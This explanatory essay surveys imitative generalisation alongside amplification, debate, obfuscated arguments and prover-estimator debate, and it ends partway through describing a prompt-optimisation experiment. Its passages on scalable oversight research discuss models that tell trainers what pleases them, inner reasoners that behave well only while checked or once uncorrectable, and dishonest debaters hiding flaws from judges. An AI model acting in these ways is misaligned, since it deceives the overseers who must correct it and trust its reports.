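# Imitative Generalisation: Beth Barnes's 2021 Write-up, Its Weak Points and Its Place in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

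## What amplification and debate could not reach

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI (Filan, 2021), published "Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')" in January 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. The post explains a simplified form of a training scheme that her colleague Paul Christiano had published in July 2020.

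The scheme was meant to supplement two older ideas for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. One was iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. A person splits a question too big to answer alone into smaller ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines their answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model. For example, to decide whether a 400-page lease treats the tenant fairly, the person might ask one copy what the landlord can do about the rent and another how the tenancy can be ended, then judge the lease from a dozen short replies. After training, one copy can assess a whole lease, and the person can move on to a question about all the leases in a city.

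Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proposed in 2018, trains two models to argue against each other before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function, the opponent disputes one call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. The judge can check this without having read the program.

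Both methods assume that a hard question breaks into steps small enough for a person to check, even if nobody could check all of them. Support for debate came from a mathematical proof that a judge with modest computing power can use it to get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

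### Knowledge without an argument

In his June 2020 essay "Inaccessible Information", Christiano calls information accessible if overseers can check it directly, or if a model that learned to report checkable things would also report it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. For example, a model that predicts very well what a person, Alice, will say next may do so by modelling her thoughts in detail. Its developers can compare the predicted words with her actual words, but they have nothing to compare a report of her thoughts with, so her thoughts are accessible only if correct reporting transfers to them. Similarly, how much money a bank customer really has may be inaccessible even though the figure on the bank statement is accessible. One reader objected that correct transfer is little help to overseers who cannot tell it from incorrect transfer. On that view, even less information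 would count as accessible.

A model learns much of this knowledge by fitting data, and the only support for it may be that it has predicted well so far. The same is true of some scientific theories, but those are usually simple, and Christiano worried about them less. He worried more about something like intuition. A programmer may sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain but be able to give little reason beyond years of experience and a good record. Such a claim has no chain of reasoning for a debate to examine step by step, and splitting the question among helpers does not produce the knowledge either. Christiano therefore doubted that amplification or debate could be a complete solution on its own.

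Developers could train a model to report Alice's thoughts by rewarding statements that sound plausible and agree with everything they can check. A model can earn that reward by putting its picture of her mind into words, or by working out which answer the trainers will like best. Christiano argued that, once a model understands its own training, pleasing the trainers scores at least as well as honesty and may be simpler to learn, because the model doesn't have to translate its internal picture into language. He expected the lack of honest answers to put people at a competitive disadvantage. A company that acted only on quickly measurable results would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill. He feared that people who could ask their AI systems only about checkable quantities would lose ground in the same way to systems that used everything they knew to pursue some other goal.

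In a companion essay, "Better priors as a safety problem", Christiano traced part of the trouble to the prior, meaning how plausible each hypothesis is before the data come in. Bayes' rule gives its role:

P(z | D) ∝ P(z) · P(D | z)

The probability of a hypothesis z after seeing data D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of D given z. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the prior alone determines which is more probable, and therefore what a learner predicts in cases the data don't cover. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its training procedure acts as one. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, observed that training may favour the network with the smallest weights, or the one easiest for the search to find, and that neither is close to what a person would believe after absorbing the same data.

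With unlimited data this would hardly matter. If a prior P is broad enough to cover every computable hypothesis, then for any computable rival Q there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c · Q(x) for all data x, which limits how much worse P can be. But with limited data, the best explanation under a clumsy prior may be an indirect one. Christiano's example is a programming language in which one must type every character ten times. The shortest program that explains the data may well begin by building an interpreter for a better language. He argued that a network might likewise do best by containing a reasoner with a better prior than its own, and that this reasoner might predict well only as a means to some goal. It would predict faithfully while people checked, but might not afterwards. The argument has no experimental support, and Christiano called its practical importance unclear.

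Christiano proposed a remedy in *Learning the prior*, published on 5 July 2020. People's judgement of what is plausible guides the choice of hypothesis, and machine learning only imitates how people apply that hypothesis. Christiano thought this could "potentially resolve" the issue he had raised a month earlier, but said he was nowhere near a convincing case that it was feasible.

The restriction to imitation is meant to keep the data IID (independent and identically distributed), which in practice means that training and test cases come at random from the same pool. Forecasts about past years and questions about future years are different pools, so a network trained on past forecasts must extrapolate using its own prior. If people instead answer a random sample of the future questions, a network that imitates them only has to fill in the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on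 the post that this still allows rare catastrophic failures. A model that trains on N answers and then gives 10N more could produce a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being caught in training and would produce one catastrophic answer on average in use. Christiano agreed that IID training bounds only average quality and that failures this rare need a separate remedy.

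### Arguments too large to search

The other limit came out of debate experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Human experts stood in for powerful models, with one debater honestly defending the right answer and another defending a wrong one. The questions came mostly from the book *Thinking Physics*, for instance whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

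Early debates in free text fell well short of that, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team responded with a fixed structure, in which each round narrows to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording: "the iceberg's displacement" could mean that of the ice alone or of the ice with its trapped air, whichever suited the moment. So the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent who has not seen how the debate went on. (Human debaters could only approximate this, for example with teammates.)

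A harder problem had already appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure the jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. She also had an argument from the Bernoulli principle that they would not, and although she was fairly certain it was wrong, she could not find the mistake.

By December 2020 this had become the main finding, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither knows where. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They had screened their judges, accepting people who passed a short test of critical reasoning but missed at least one easy physics problem, so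 that the physics would stay hard for them.

The trick works as follows. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way with a new statement. This gives four assertions, one of them false, and each has a one-quarter chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and still only one is false. The honest debater can say only that any given step has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

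To a judge, an honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one with a hidden flaw. The honest argument may also be long, and one wrong step may be enough to invalidate it, so a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain an error somewhere. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is also correct. The honest debater could argue that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious, but that suspicion may rest on an expert's feel for physics problems, which a lay judge cannot assess.

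The evidence is qualitative: argument trees and the experimenters' experience with them. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically". Still, the problem severely limits what debate can achieve in theory. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if debaters have limited computing power, debate can support essentially only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify themselves, which is far short of PSPACE. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer and get a wrong result that looks right.

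*Learning the prior* was by then more than five months old, so Christiano cannot have devised it to fix obfuscated arguments, but the finding gave it another use. If people cannot verify a conclusion through debate, they may need grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data, and Barnes and Christiano named *Learning the prior* as an approach they were considering for that. According to a comment under their post, debate probably works badly for knowledge "gained through finding patterns in data", and imitative generalisation is an attempt to fill that gap.

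### Prover-estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments were still an open problem in May 2025, when UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* listed a solution among the things debate needs. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* presented a protocol that does not require anyone to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves down to that subclaim. She earns a reward only if later estimates, or a human judgment in the last round, show an error in the direction she named. If one of q subclaims is false and neither party knows which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only 1/q, so she gains almost nothing from the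 obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum expected reward against any estimator, and that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps her average reward low without needing much more computation than she does. The guarantee for the honest prover assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. They calculate that a finding supported by two thirds of studies has ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its q steps fails has ρ = q, and the protocol then has no advantage over ordinary recursive debate. (This definition of stability comes from a July 2026 revision, with three new co-authors who found and fixed an error in the main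 theorem of the 2025 version, which defined stability differently.) The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so it cannot be used in practice, and whether training would find such an estimator is an empirical question. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have begun to test the protocol on language models with reinforcement learning.

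In the comments to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau asked why, since the new protocol stops dishonest arguments from winning, which he thought should be news to most people. Barnes answered that she had never doubted that rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated would be safe. She saw the difficulty as accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. She seems to be right, since the proof guarantees nothing for an honest prover whose workable arguments are all unstable. She also noted that even a protocol that could tell honest arguments from dishonest ones would miss whatever models know without any argument that humans can understand.

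### The problem as Barnes stated it

Barnes wrote about that remaining knowledge in January 2021. People can train a model only on questions whose answers they can judge. She defined these questions broadly, including those where people can recognise a good answer, those where amplification or debate lets them recognise a good explanation, and those that an experiment can settle. She still thought it unlikely that they would cover everything a model might learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. On other questions, the model's answers depend on how it generalises, and one natural way to generalise is to answer as a human would, even where the model has learned enough to give a better answer. If asked about its own plan, such a model would describe the consequences its overseers expect and leave out those that only it can predict.

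## How imitative generalisation works, step by step

Christiano began his explanation of the method with a case that needs no machine learning. Let D be forecasting questions from the last few years, with their outcomes, and let D′ be questions about the coming years. If both sets are small and human-quality forecasts are good enough, a person can study D and use what they learn to answer every question in D′.

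If only D′ is too large for people to work through, they can study D and answer a random sample of D′, and a model that imitates them answers the rest. Imitative generalisation is for cases where D is too large as well. D may hold billions of examples, but the forecasters only have time to read a few pages, so they get a hypothesis z, a few pages of background that they take as true. For forecasting, z might contain rules for extending trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of many quantities. People judge how plausible z is before anyone checks it against the data (the human prior) and how probable each answer is if z is true (the human likelihood). They judge answers one example at a time, so nobody has to read all of D. A computer searches for a z that people find plausible and that leads them to the right answers on D.

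David Krueger asked in a comment on Barnes's post why not just ask people what they conclude from D. Barnes replied that people can't take in all of D, and that the aim is to approximate what they would conclude if they could.

### The procedure

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a version of the procedure with three models. One predicts the human prior, one the human likelihood on D, and one the human likelihood on D′.

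1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, and developers train the prior model to predict those judgments. People also judge how probable the known answer y to a question x in D would be if z were true, and developers train the likelihood model for D on that.
2. A search looks for z*, the candidate with the highest value of

   log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

   where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in D and the two models supply the probabilities.
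3. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge those too, and developers keep retraining both models.
4. People receive z* and use it to answer a sample of the questions in D′. Developers train the likelihood model for D′ on these answers, and it then answers the rest.

The retraining in step 3 matters because the search selects only for a high score. If the models were trained only on early candidates, they might badly overrate some later one, and the search would tend to find it. Christiano pointed out that the likelihood model needs to be accurate only for hypotheses close to the current z, which may not be much harder than learning to predict without any z.

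Few people could state the probability of a long text, so Barnes has them compare two candidates, or two examples, and trains the models on their preferences, as developers already do when they adjust language models to human tastes. Christiano suggested asking for the ratio between two prior probabilities. This is more informative than a bare preference because it shows how much more plausible one candidate is than another, which the search requires to weigh the prior against the likelihood.

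### The match with Bayesian updating

The score in step 2 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the examples in D are independent of one another once z is given, then

log P(z | D) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) + a constant

and the z with the highest score is also the most probable one after seeing D. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written for a training programme in AI safety, derives the objective in this way.

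A full Bayesian would keep every hypothesis and weight each by its probability, rather than use only the most probable one. This matters for planning. If the data leave open whether each person with a new disease infects two others or three, a forecaster who reads only "2.5" will be too confident. Christiano therefore wanted z to describe a distribution, for instance that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Barnes likewise told Filan that the search should give the best distribution, not a point estimate.

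For this case Barnes replaces the log prior with a measure of how far z departs from the human prior, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If h is a single hypothesis and z a distribution over such hypotheses, the search maximises

Σ E[log P(y | x, h)] − KL(z ‖ prior)

where E is the average over hypotheses h drawn from z. The best z is then exactly the distribution that a Bayesian would hold after updating on all of D. (Barnes's formula adds the divergence instead of subtracting it, evidently a slip.) The equivalence is exact only if the log probabilities are averages over the separate hypotheses. People who read z and give one overall probability for each answer, as a forecaster naturally would, are computing something slightly different. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds it hard to see how any of the concrete descriptions of the method could produce more than a point estimate, and the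 worked example in Barnes's post does produce one.

### Huskies on snow

That example concerns dog breeds. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. D is a set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In D′, which has no labels, some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network trained on D may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, and it will then misclassify the huskies on grass.

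Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling the pictures. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the lower half" fit D equally well, but people find the description of the dog far more plausible. If that description becomes part of z*, the labellers can recognise a husky on grass, and the final model learns to do the same.

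Barnes gives no figures, so those below are invented. They cover 100 photographs of huskies and use natural logarithms. The third column shows the probability that labellers give to the correct label when they follow the instruction.

| Instruction | Log prior | Probability per label | Log likelihood of 100 labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog, clearly described | −20 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −30.5 |
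| White pixels below | −60 | 0.9 | −10.5 | −70.5 |
| Wolf-like dog, vaguely described | −20 | 0.6 | −51.1 | −71.1 |

When the description is clear, the human prior determines the result, and the sensible instruction scores 40 points higher than the rule about white pixels. When the description is vague, labellers are so unsure of the correct answers that the rule about white pixels scores slightly higher. The search would then return the rule that the method was meant to avoid.

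The prior enters the score once, however large D is, but every photograph adds a term to the likelihood. A lead of 40 points means that people find one instruction about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as plausible as the other, yet the vague description loses this lead at the 99th photograph. If the vague description were good enough for labellers to give each correct label a probability of 0.85, it would lose the lead at the 700th. With billions of examples, a very small difference in usefulness outweighs almost any prior. The human prior therefore reliably rejects a strange rule only when people also have a sensible rule that they can apply about as accurately.

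Barnes wrote that the labels on D′ should be correct as long as the models can learn the human prior and likelihood from plenty of IID samples. On these figures, that condition is not enough, because the candidates must also include instructions that people can follow well. Barnes acknowledged that the example was unrealistic. Anyone who really wanted to label dogs would give the labellers a guidebook or let them study D. The method makes sense where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to pick up from a few examples.

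### What the imitating models learn

Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Learning the prior*, doubted that the division of labour would hold. He thought a large model that learns to predict human answers might itself store facts about the data, so its predictions would no longer depend much on z.

Christiano answered that such facts would not help the model, because it never trains on the true answers. If a labeller with a vague description gives "husky" a probability of 0.6, the model does best by predicting 0.6, even when the dog is certainly a husky. The true labels in D affect only the choice of z, so knowledge from D can improve the predictions only through z, where people can judge whether it is plausible. A model trained on the true labels could learn the rule about snow directly, without any influence from the human prior.

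Richard Ngo, who had given feedback on the work, asked whether a simpler scheme would do as well. Developers could train an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would tie the explanation to the oracle's actual reasoning, so it might not help predict how the oracle will behave on new questions. Imitative generalisation instead scores z on the predictions that people make with it.

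Another commenter, Sanghyeon Seo, illustrates the difference with two battles, in which 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. Both results fit the explanation that the larger side wins. They also fit a stranger one, that a side wins if it is exactly ten times as large and the outcome is otherwise random. An oracle could use the strange rule while offering the sensible explanation, and it would earn full reward on both battles. If it were then asked about 50 soldiers against 10, it would give even odds. People who predict from the sensible explanation would say that the 50 will win, and so would a model trained to imitate them.

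### What the IID set-up buys

As long as the retraining in step 3 keeps pace with the search, every model in the procedure answers questions from the same pool it trained on. Developers can therefore compare any of the final model's answers about D′ with what a person using z* would say. Barnes thought this removes the risk that the model misleads its overseers on every question they can't check, and leaves only rare or random misbehaviour to worry about.

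Christiano's concession to Kokotajlo, that IID training bounds only average quality, still applies, but he thought the method changes what developers can do about rare failures. One common remedy is adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. This only works if someone can tell good answers from bad ones, and he argued that without the method, overseers lacked the knowledge to do so. Once people have z*, the remaining problem is the ordinary one of making a model reliable, which he did not claim to have solved. In practice the questions will still change between training and use, and an image classifier trained this way would still be open to adversarial examples, pictures altered so that a model misclassifies them.

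The network's own prior also still has some influence. Another commenter noted that two networks of different design, trained on the same human answers, would almost surely differ on some of the questions that humans had not answered.

None of this protects against a bad z*. If the search selects the rule about snow, people will apply it to D′, the model will imitate them accurately, and spot checks will find no disagreement between the model and the people.

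### A library too large to read

A few pages of background can't hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano accepted that forecasts made this way would be at human level only in a narrow sense, and would be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D. To be competitive, the forecasts would have to be at least as good as those of a model fitted directly to the data.

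His fuller version therefore lets z be something like a library of books about the world, which nobody reads in full. To predict the answer to a question, two models debate what to expect if everything in the library is true, and each quotes short passages in support. A human judge can follow the debate while understanding almost none of the library. Amplification could replace debate here, and either method could also supply the prior by helping people assess how plausible the library is. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to a person answering questions with a few hours' access to Wikipedia before each one. The answers would go well beyond what the person knew beforehand but would still rest on human judgement.

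Such a library might run to trillions of words, too many to write out. Christiano proposed representing it with another model, which could, for example, produce the i-th word when given the number i. He doubted that plain text would work and preferred a structure in which each complicated item leads to slightly simpler ones, until the items are simple enough for a person to read. This way, the model only has to unpack one level at a time.

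The search would also become harder, because every step would change a whole library. Christiano proposed using amplification to train the model to generate the kinds of library that a heavily assisted human would consider. A short code would determine which library the model generates, and the search would look for the best code. People would not be able to read the code, only the parts of the library that the model unpacks from it. Christiano later moved away from representing z through a separate model.

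A reader, jon_crescent, objected that the models helping people with D′ are also trained by machine learning. If they have learned to help on D, the method again depends on how a network extrapolates. Christiano replied that developers should train them on D′ as well, or use separate models, and should never use models trained only on D for D′. A passage of the library that matters only for D′ might also escape scrutiny during the search. Christiano expected the model that evaluates the prior to look at such passages anyway, since it could use them to show that the library is needlessly complicated.

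Imitative generalisation therefore does not replace amplification and debate. Barnes's simplified version leaves them out, but the full version needs them to score z and to use it, and would inherit their faults. Like any other debate, a debate about what a library implies can contain an obfuscated argument. Christiano thought the new role raised the standard a little, because amplification or debate now had to produce the right prior as well as the right answers. When he wrote, it was an open question whether either would work at all.

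### What it adds to amplification and debate

In the interview with Filan, Barnes described debate as resting on top of imitative generalisation, and gave the example of two debaters solving a physics problem. One prefers to use conservation of energy and the other prefers to use forces, and their only reason for choosing an approach is that it has worked better on past problems. In ordinary debate, a debater could claim that the approach did well on both the first and second halves of those problems. The opponent could challenge either claim, which would then be split again, down to single cases. With z*, the debaters can look up when each approach tends to work, based on all the data. The search for z* has already gone through the data once, and later debates can reuse the result.

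Lukas Finnveden asked whether this makes AI systems any safer or only more capable. He pointed out that without z, people and their AI assistants could still search D for whatever they needed. He didn't see why z would make amplification or debate more aligned, though it might make them much more competitive.

Suppose a model can answer a question only because it has learned from a large dataset. Overseers who rely on debate alone have three options: go through the dataset again for each such question, which is very slow; refuse to trust the answer, which loses its usefulness; or trust it without checking, which is unsafe. Barnes saw imitative generalisation as a way to widen the range of questions that get aligned answers in a reasonable number of steps.

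Finnveden also asked whether the method would let amplification solve more problems, not counting those that would take absurd amounts of computation. Barnes said it would. Debate alone would need branches as large as the whole training dataset, at arbitrary points in the argument, to answer everything that debate combined with imitative generalisation can answer. The judge's work is manageable, because with a billion examples, about 30 halvings lead from a claim about all of them to a claim about one. But an honest debater has to know which half contains the false claim, and without something like z* that may mean going through the data again.

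In a comment on *Learning the prior*, jon_crescent proposed a version of Finnveden's suggestion, in which amplification runs on D′ with D as an extra input. Christiano replied that amplification would still have to work out how to use D and get at least as much from it as ordinary machine learning does. Jon_crescent agreed that if z can be much smaller than D, it is clearly better to distil D once and use the result for every question.

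## Weak points: the form of the hypothesis, the search and the human prior

A z of one or two sentences can tell people what they need to know about huskies. For harder subjects, Barnes wanted z to be able to represent anything a neural network could learn, while still being easy to optimise and understandable to people. She called this a core difficulty of the method and considered two forms for z, a long text and a neural network with written notes on its parts.

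### Text

People can follow a text one sentence at a time, but a computer has trouble improving it. Developers normally train a network by calculating how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce it. A word like "fluffy" can't be changed to "curly" in tiny steps, so a search over texts has to propose a new wording and test it.

A text may also leave out much of what a network has learned. Barnes thought that explaining in words how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples, because people recognise dogs largely by unconscious pattern-matching. Labellers who look for features on a written list may therefore do worse than a network. Diagrams would help with dogs, since people take in pictures well. She was much less sure how to help anyone understand instructions about protein folding.

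### A network with notes

In the other form, the notes might label neuron 327 as indicating dog ears and the last neuron as indicating a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that leads them to the right labels on D when they trust the notes. It can start from a network already trained on D, which will contain useful features of dogs. People label a new picture by running the network, and the notes may help them answer other questions about the picture.

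People can also use parts of the network without knowing how those parts work. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. With only a text, this person would have to calculate pixel by pixel where the edges are in each picture. If they had a network whose parts were annotated with notes such as "floppy ears" and "tail", they could run those parts and reason from the results.

But the notes may be false. Suppose the part that detects snow carries the note "husky". Every husky in D stands on snow, so people who trust this note will label D as accurately as they would with a true one. The likelihood therefore can't expose the mistake, and catching it is left to the human prior, which here covers whether the network's structure makes sense given its notes. If a person saw that a strong signal from a "snow detector" sets off the "husky detector" without any contribution from ears,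 tail or coat, they could reject the combination as implausible.

This check works only if the snow detector's note is accurate. If the note says "thick white coat", the connection to "husky" looks sensible, and the person has to go a level deeper to find out what the detector actually responds to. At some deeper level, they reach parts that people were meant to use without understanding. Using parts this way helps the blind labeller, but it limits how far anyone can check the notes.

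Strong connections can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how components that never interact on real data can still have large weights between them, because a network has to pass many signals through a limited space. A person who saw such a connection between snow and huskies might reject a sound network. To avoid this, they would need to watch the network run as well as read its structure.

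### Microscope AI

The annotated network resembles Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. As Barnes paraphrases it, developers train a network, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and give that knowledge to people (with AI assistance if needed), who then do the task themselves. The developers never use the network itself, so they deploy nothing resembling an agent. People can also inspect the knowledge before using it and so avoid unknowingly relying on a concept that generalises badly.

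Microscope AI extracts readable knowledge from a network after training, whereas imitative generalisation searches for it directly. People's sense of what is plausible can therefore influence which network imitative generalisation finds. Both ideas need a readable form of what the network knows, which Barnes noted might not exist for every network. Her example of what it might look like was OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the important neurons and layers in several image networks. The team that built it learned a lot from browsing it about how to tell dog breeds apart, though Barnes found it hard to say whether people could use everything the networks knew.

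The two ideas later became more similar. About a year after his original proposal, Christiano wrote that z* would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network that ordinary training would produce. Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, also came to think that z would probably be a set of weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then reduce to a version of Microscope AI.

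Microscope AI in its full form needs a nearly complete account of a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into readable components, but has shifted over the past year towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because it urgently needed to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the shift alone is not evidence that full understanding is impossible.

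### The cost of the search

Christiano saw two threats to competitiveness. The first, the limit to human-level forecasts, led him to propose the library. The second was the difficulty of the search. Ordinary training fits one network to D, whereas imitative generalisation has to search for z while retraining the models that score it. Christiano wanted this to be nearly as easy as ordinary training, but every part of it looked harder.

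To make the search easier, Christiano suggested that people write hypotheses, or small changes to the current one, and that developers train a model to imitate them. As with the library, a short code would determine which hypothesis the model produces, but here the code would be a string of numbers. For dog breeds, one code might produce "wolf-like, with pointed ears" and a nearby code "wolf-like, with a curled tail". The search would then adjust the numbers gradually instead of trying out wordings. Christiano hoped, and found it quite plausible, that learning to imitate human hypotheses would be easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching the codes would be easier than searching a network's weights.

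However, a model that imitates people's hypotheses will mostly produce hypotheses that people might have thought of, whereas Barnes wanted z to hold whatever a network could learn. Christiano's fuller version avoids this problem by imitating heavily assisted humans, but then the search depends on amplification as well.

Work on prompts, the written instructions given to language models, gives some idea of how much computation it takes to search for short texts. In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put automated prompt search at between 100 and 1,000 model calls for each new task. They instead train a model to write the instructions in one pass from a set of examples, which resembles Christiano's idea of learning to generate hypotheses. But these instructions are for a language model to follow, and one set is tiny compared with a library.

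### Can people judge so many claims at once?

Ngo doubted that people could supply the prior at all. He pointed out that they are bad at judging how plausible even fairly simple statements are, which is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly improves the likelihood, by collecting data. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data, and they prefer simple and elegant ones. She also argued that no available prior is better than an amplified human's best one, since amplified humans could adopt a neural network's prior if they decided it was better than their own.

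Ngo's other objection was harder to answer. A large z makes many big claims about the world, and he had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a probability to all of them being true together. People couldn't judge the claims separately and combine the results, because the claims may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Barnes replied that people would have AI assistance and would only have to say whether a change to z made it more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how serious the remaining problem was.

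Comparisons do make the task smaller. If the search replaces claim a with claim b and leaves the rest of the library, R, unchanged, the prior changes by the factor

P(b | R) / P(a | R)

and nobody has to put a number on the whole library. But R is still everything else in it. Whether a person with a new disease infects two others or three may depend on what the library says about immunity, crowding, school holidays and how hospitals count cases. An assisted human can look up a few such passages. If thousands of them matter a little, the comparison is nearly as hard as the original question.

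### "Learning the smooth prior"

Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger took up this problem in April 2022 in "Learning the smooth prior", and Spencer Becker-Kahn wrote *Notes on Learning the Prior* largely to explain it. Suppose people can examine z only through a model that produces statements s₁, s₂, … s_N about the task. The most direct reading of the human prior is then the probability that every one of them is true:

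P(z) = P(s₁ and s₂ and … and s_N)

If even one statement is certainly false, the whole library has probability zero. Otherwise, the result depends heavily on how the statements are related. If 1,000 statements each have a 99% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all are true is about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. The search uses log scores, which are about −10 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. With a billion such statements, the first score would be about −10 million and the second would still be −0.01. An error of that size could determine which library the search returns.

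People do judge whole books, and Irving thought they do so using arguments that each involve only a few statements, because they can keep the relations among a few statements in mind. He asked whether a limited number of these small judgements could be enough to recover the probability of the whole book.

One hope was that each statement depends directly on only a few neighbours. Irving gave an example that counts against this. A model may generate statements from a smooth latent space, in which nearby codes produce similar sentences. Its statements could then change gradually from "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". These two statements look independent, but every statement along the way is closely related to those near it, so the relation never clearly stops. Making the steps smaller gives each statement more close relatives,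 without limit until the model runs out of distinct sentences.

Becker-Kahn cites an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which the sentences along such a path were almost always grammatical, but one path went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A library containing both would have probability zero, so the model might have to attach a probability to each statement instead of asserting it.

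Irving also considered the assumption that P(z) can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of at most n statements. Becker-Kahn showed with a four-sided die that this is not literally true. Suppose, for instance, that the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each has probability 1/2, each pair has probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4, when the roll is 1. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", the single statements and the pairs have the same probabilities, but no roll makes all three true.

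A judge who sees only single statements and pairs cannot tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could use the same figures to argue for the wrong one. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so a misleading argument may involve very many statements. Shah wanted a way to stop debaters from using the assumption where they know it fails. Irving wanted to understand its failures well enough to know what safety margins to add. Becker-Kahn proposed classifying the patterns of dependence that break the assumption, hoping either to exclude them or to prove that every argument based on them has a much simpler rebuttal.

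Becker-Kahn was unsure whether this was worth pursuing or whether to put the effort into interpretability instead. Irving replied that interpretability would have the same problem, because if part of what a model knows is statistical, people need some simplifying assumption to understand it. He saw two ways to remain safe. The assumption might miss so little that safety margins could cover the gap, or developers might restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret, which would require a solution to eliciting latent knowledge.

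Even if the human prior were perfect, the search would use only the predictions of a network trained to imitate it. One reader of Christiano's proposal asked how a learner whose own prior might be dangerous could be used to learn a trustworthy one, since a goal-directed reasoner inside that learner would have an incentive to corrupt the result. Becker-Kahn likewise thought imitative generalisation does little to address models that behave well only as a means to some other goal. Random sampling from one pool is an idealisation, and a model might still detect the date or detect that its developers can no longer change it.

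### The evidence so far

There is no known test of the full scheme. Barnes said in her 2021 interview with Filan that she and Christiano had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work", only impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. In June 2026 a commenter called imitative generalisation promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it. But researchers have tested things that resemble each form of z.

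The comment appeared under a post about the closest experiment with text, which Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They wanted to know whether a model's learned strategies would be easier to read in a prompt than in its weights. One language model attempts a task using a prompt. A second model receives the attempts and their rewards, and proposes a better prompt. The procedure repeats these steps and keeps the prompts that earn the most reward.

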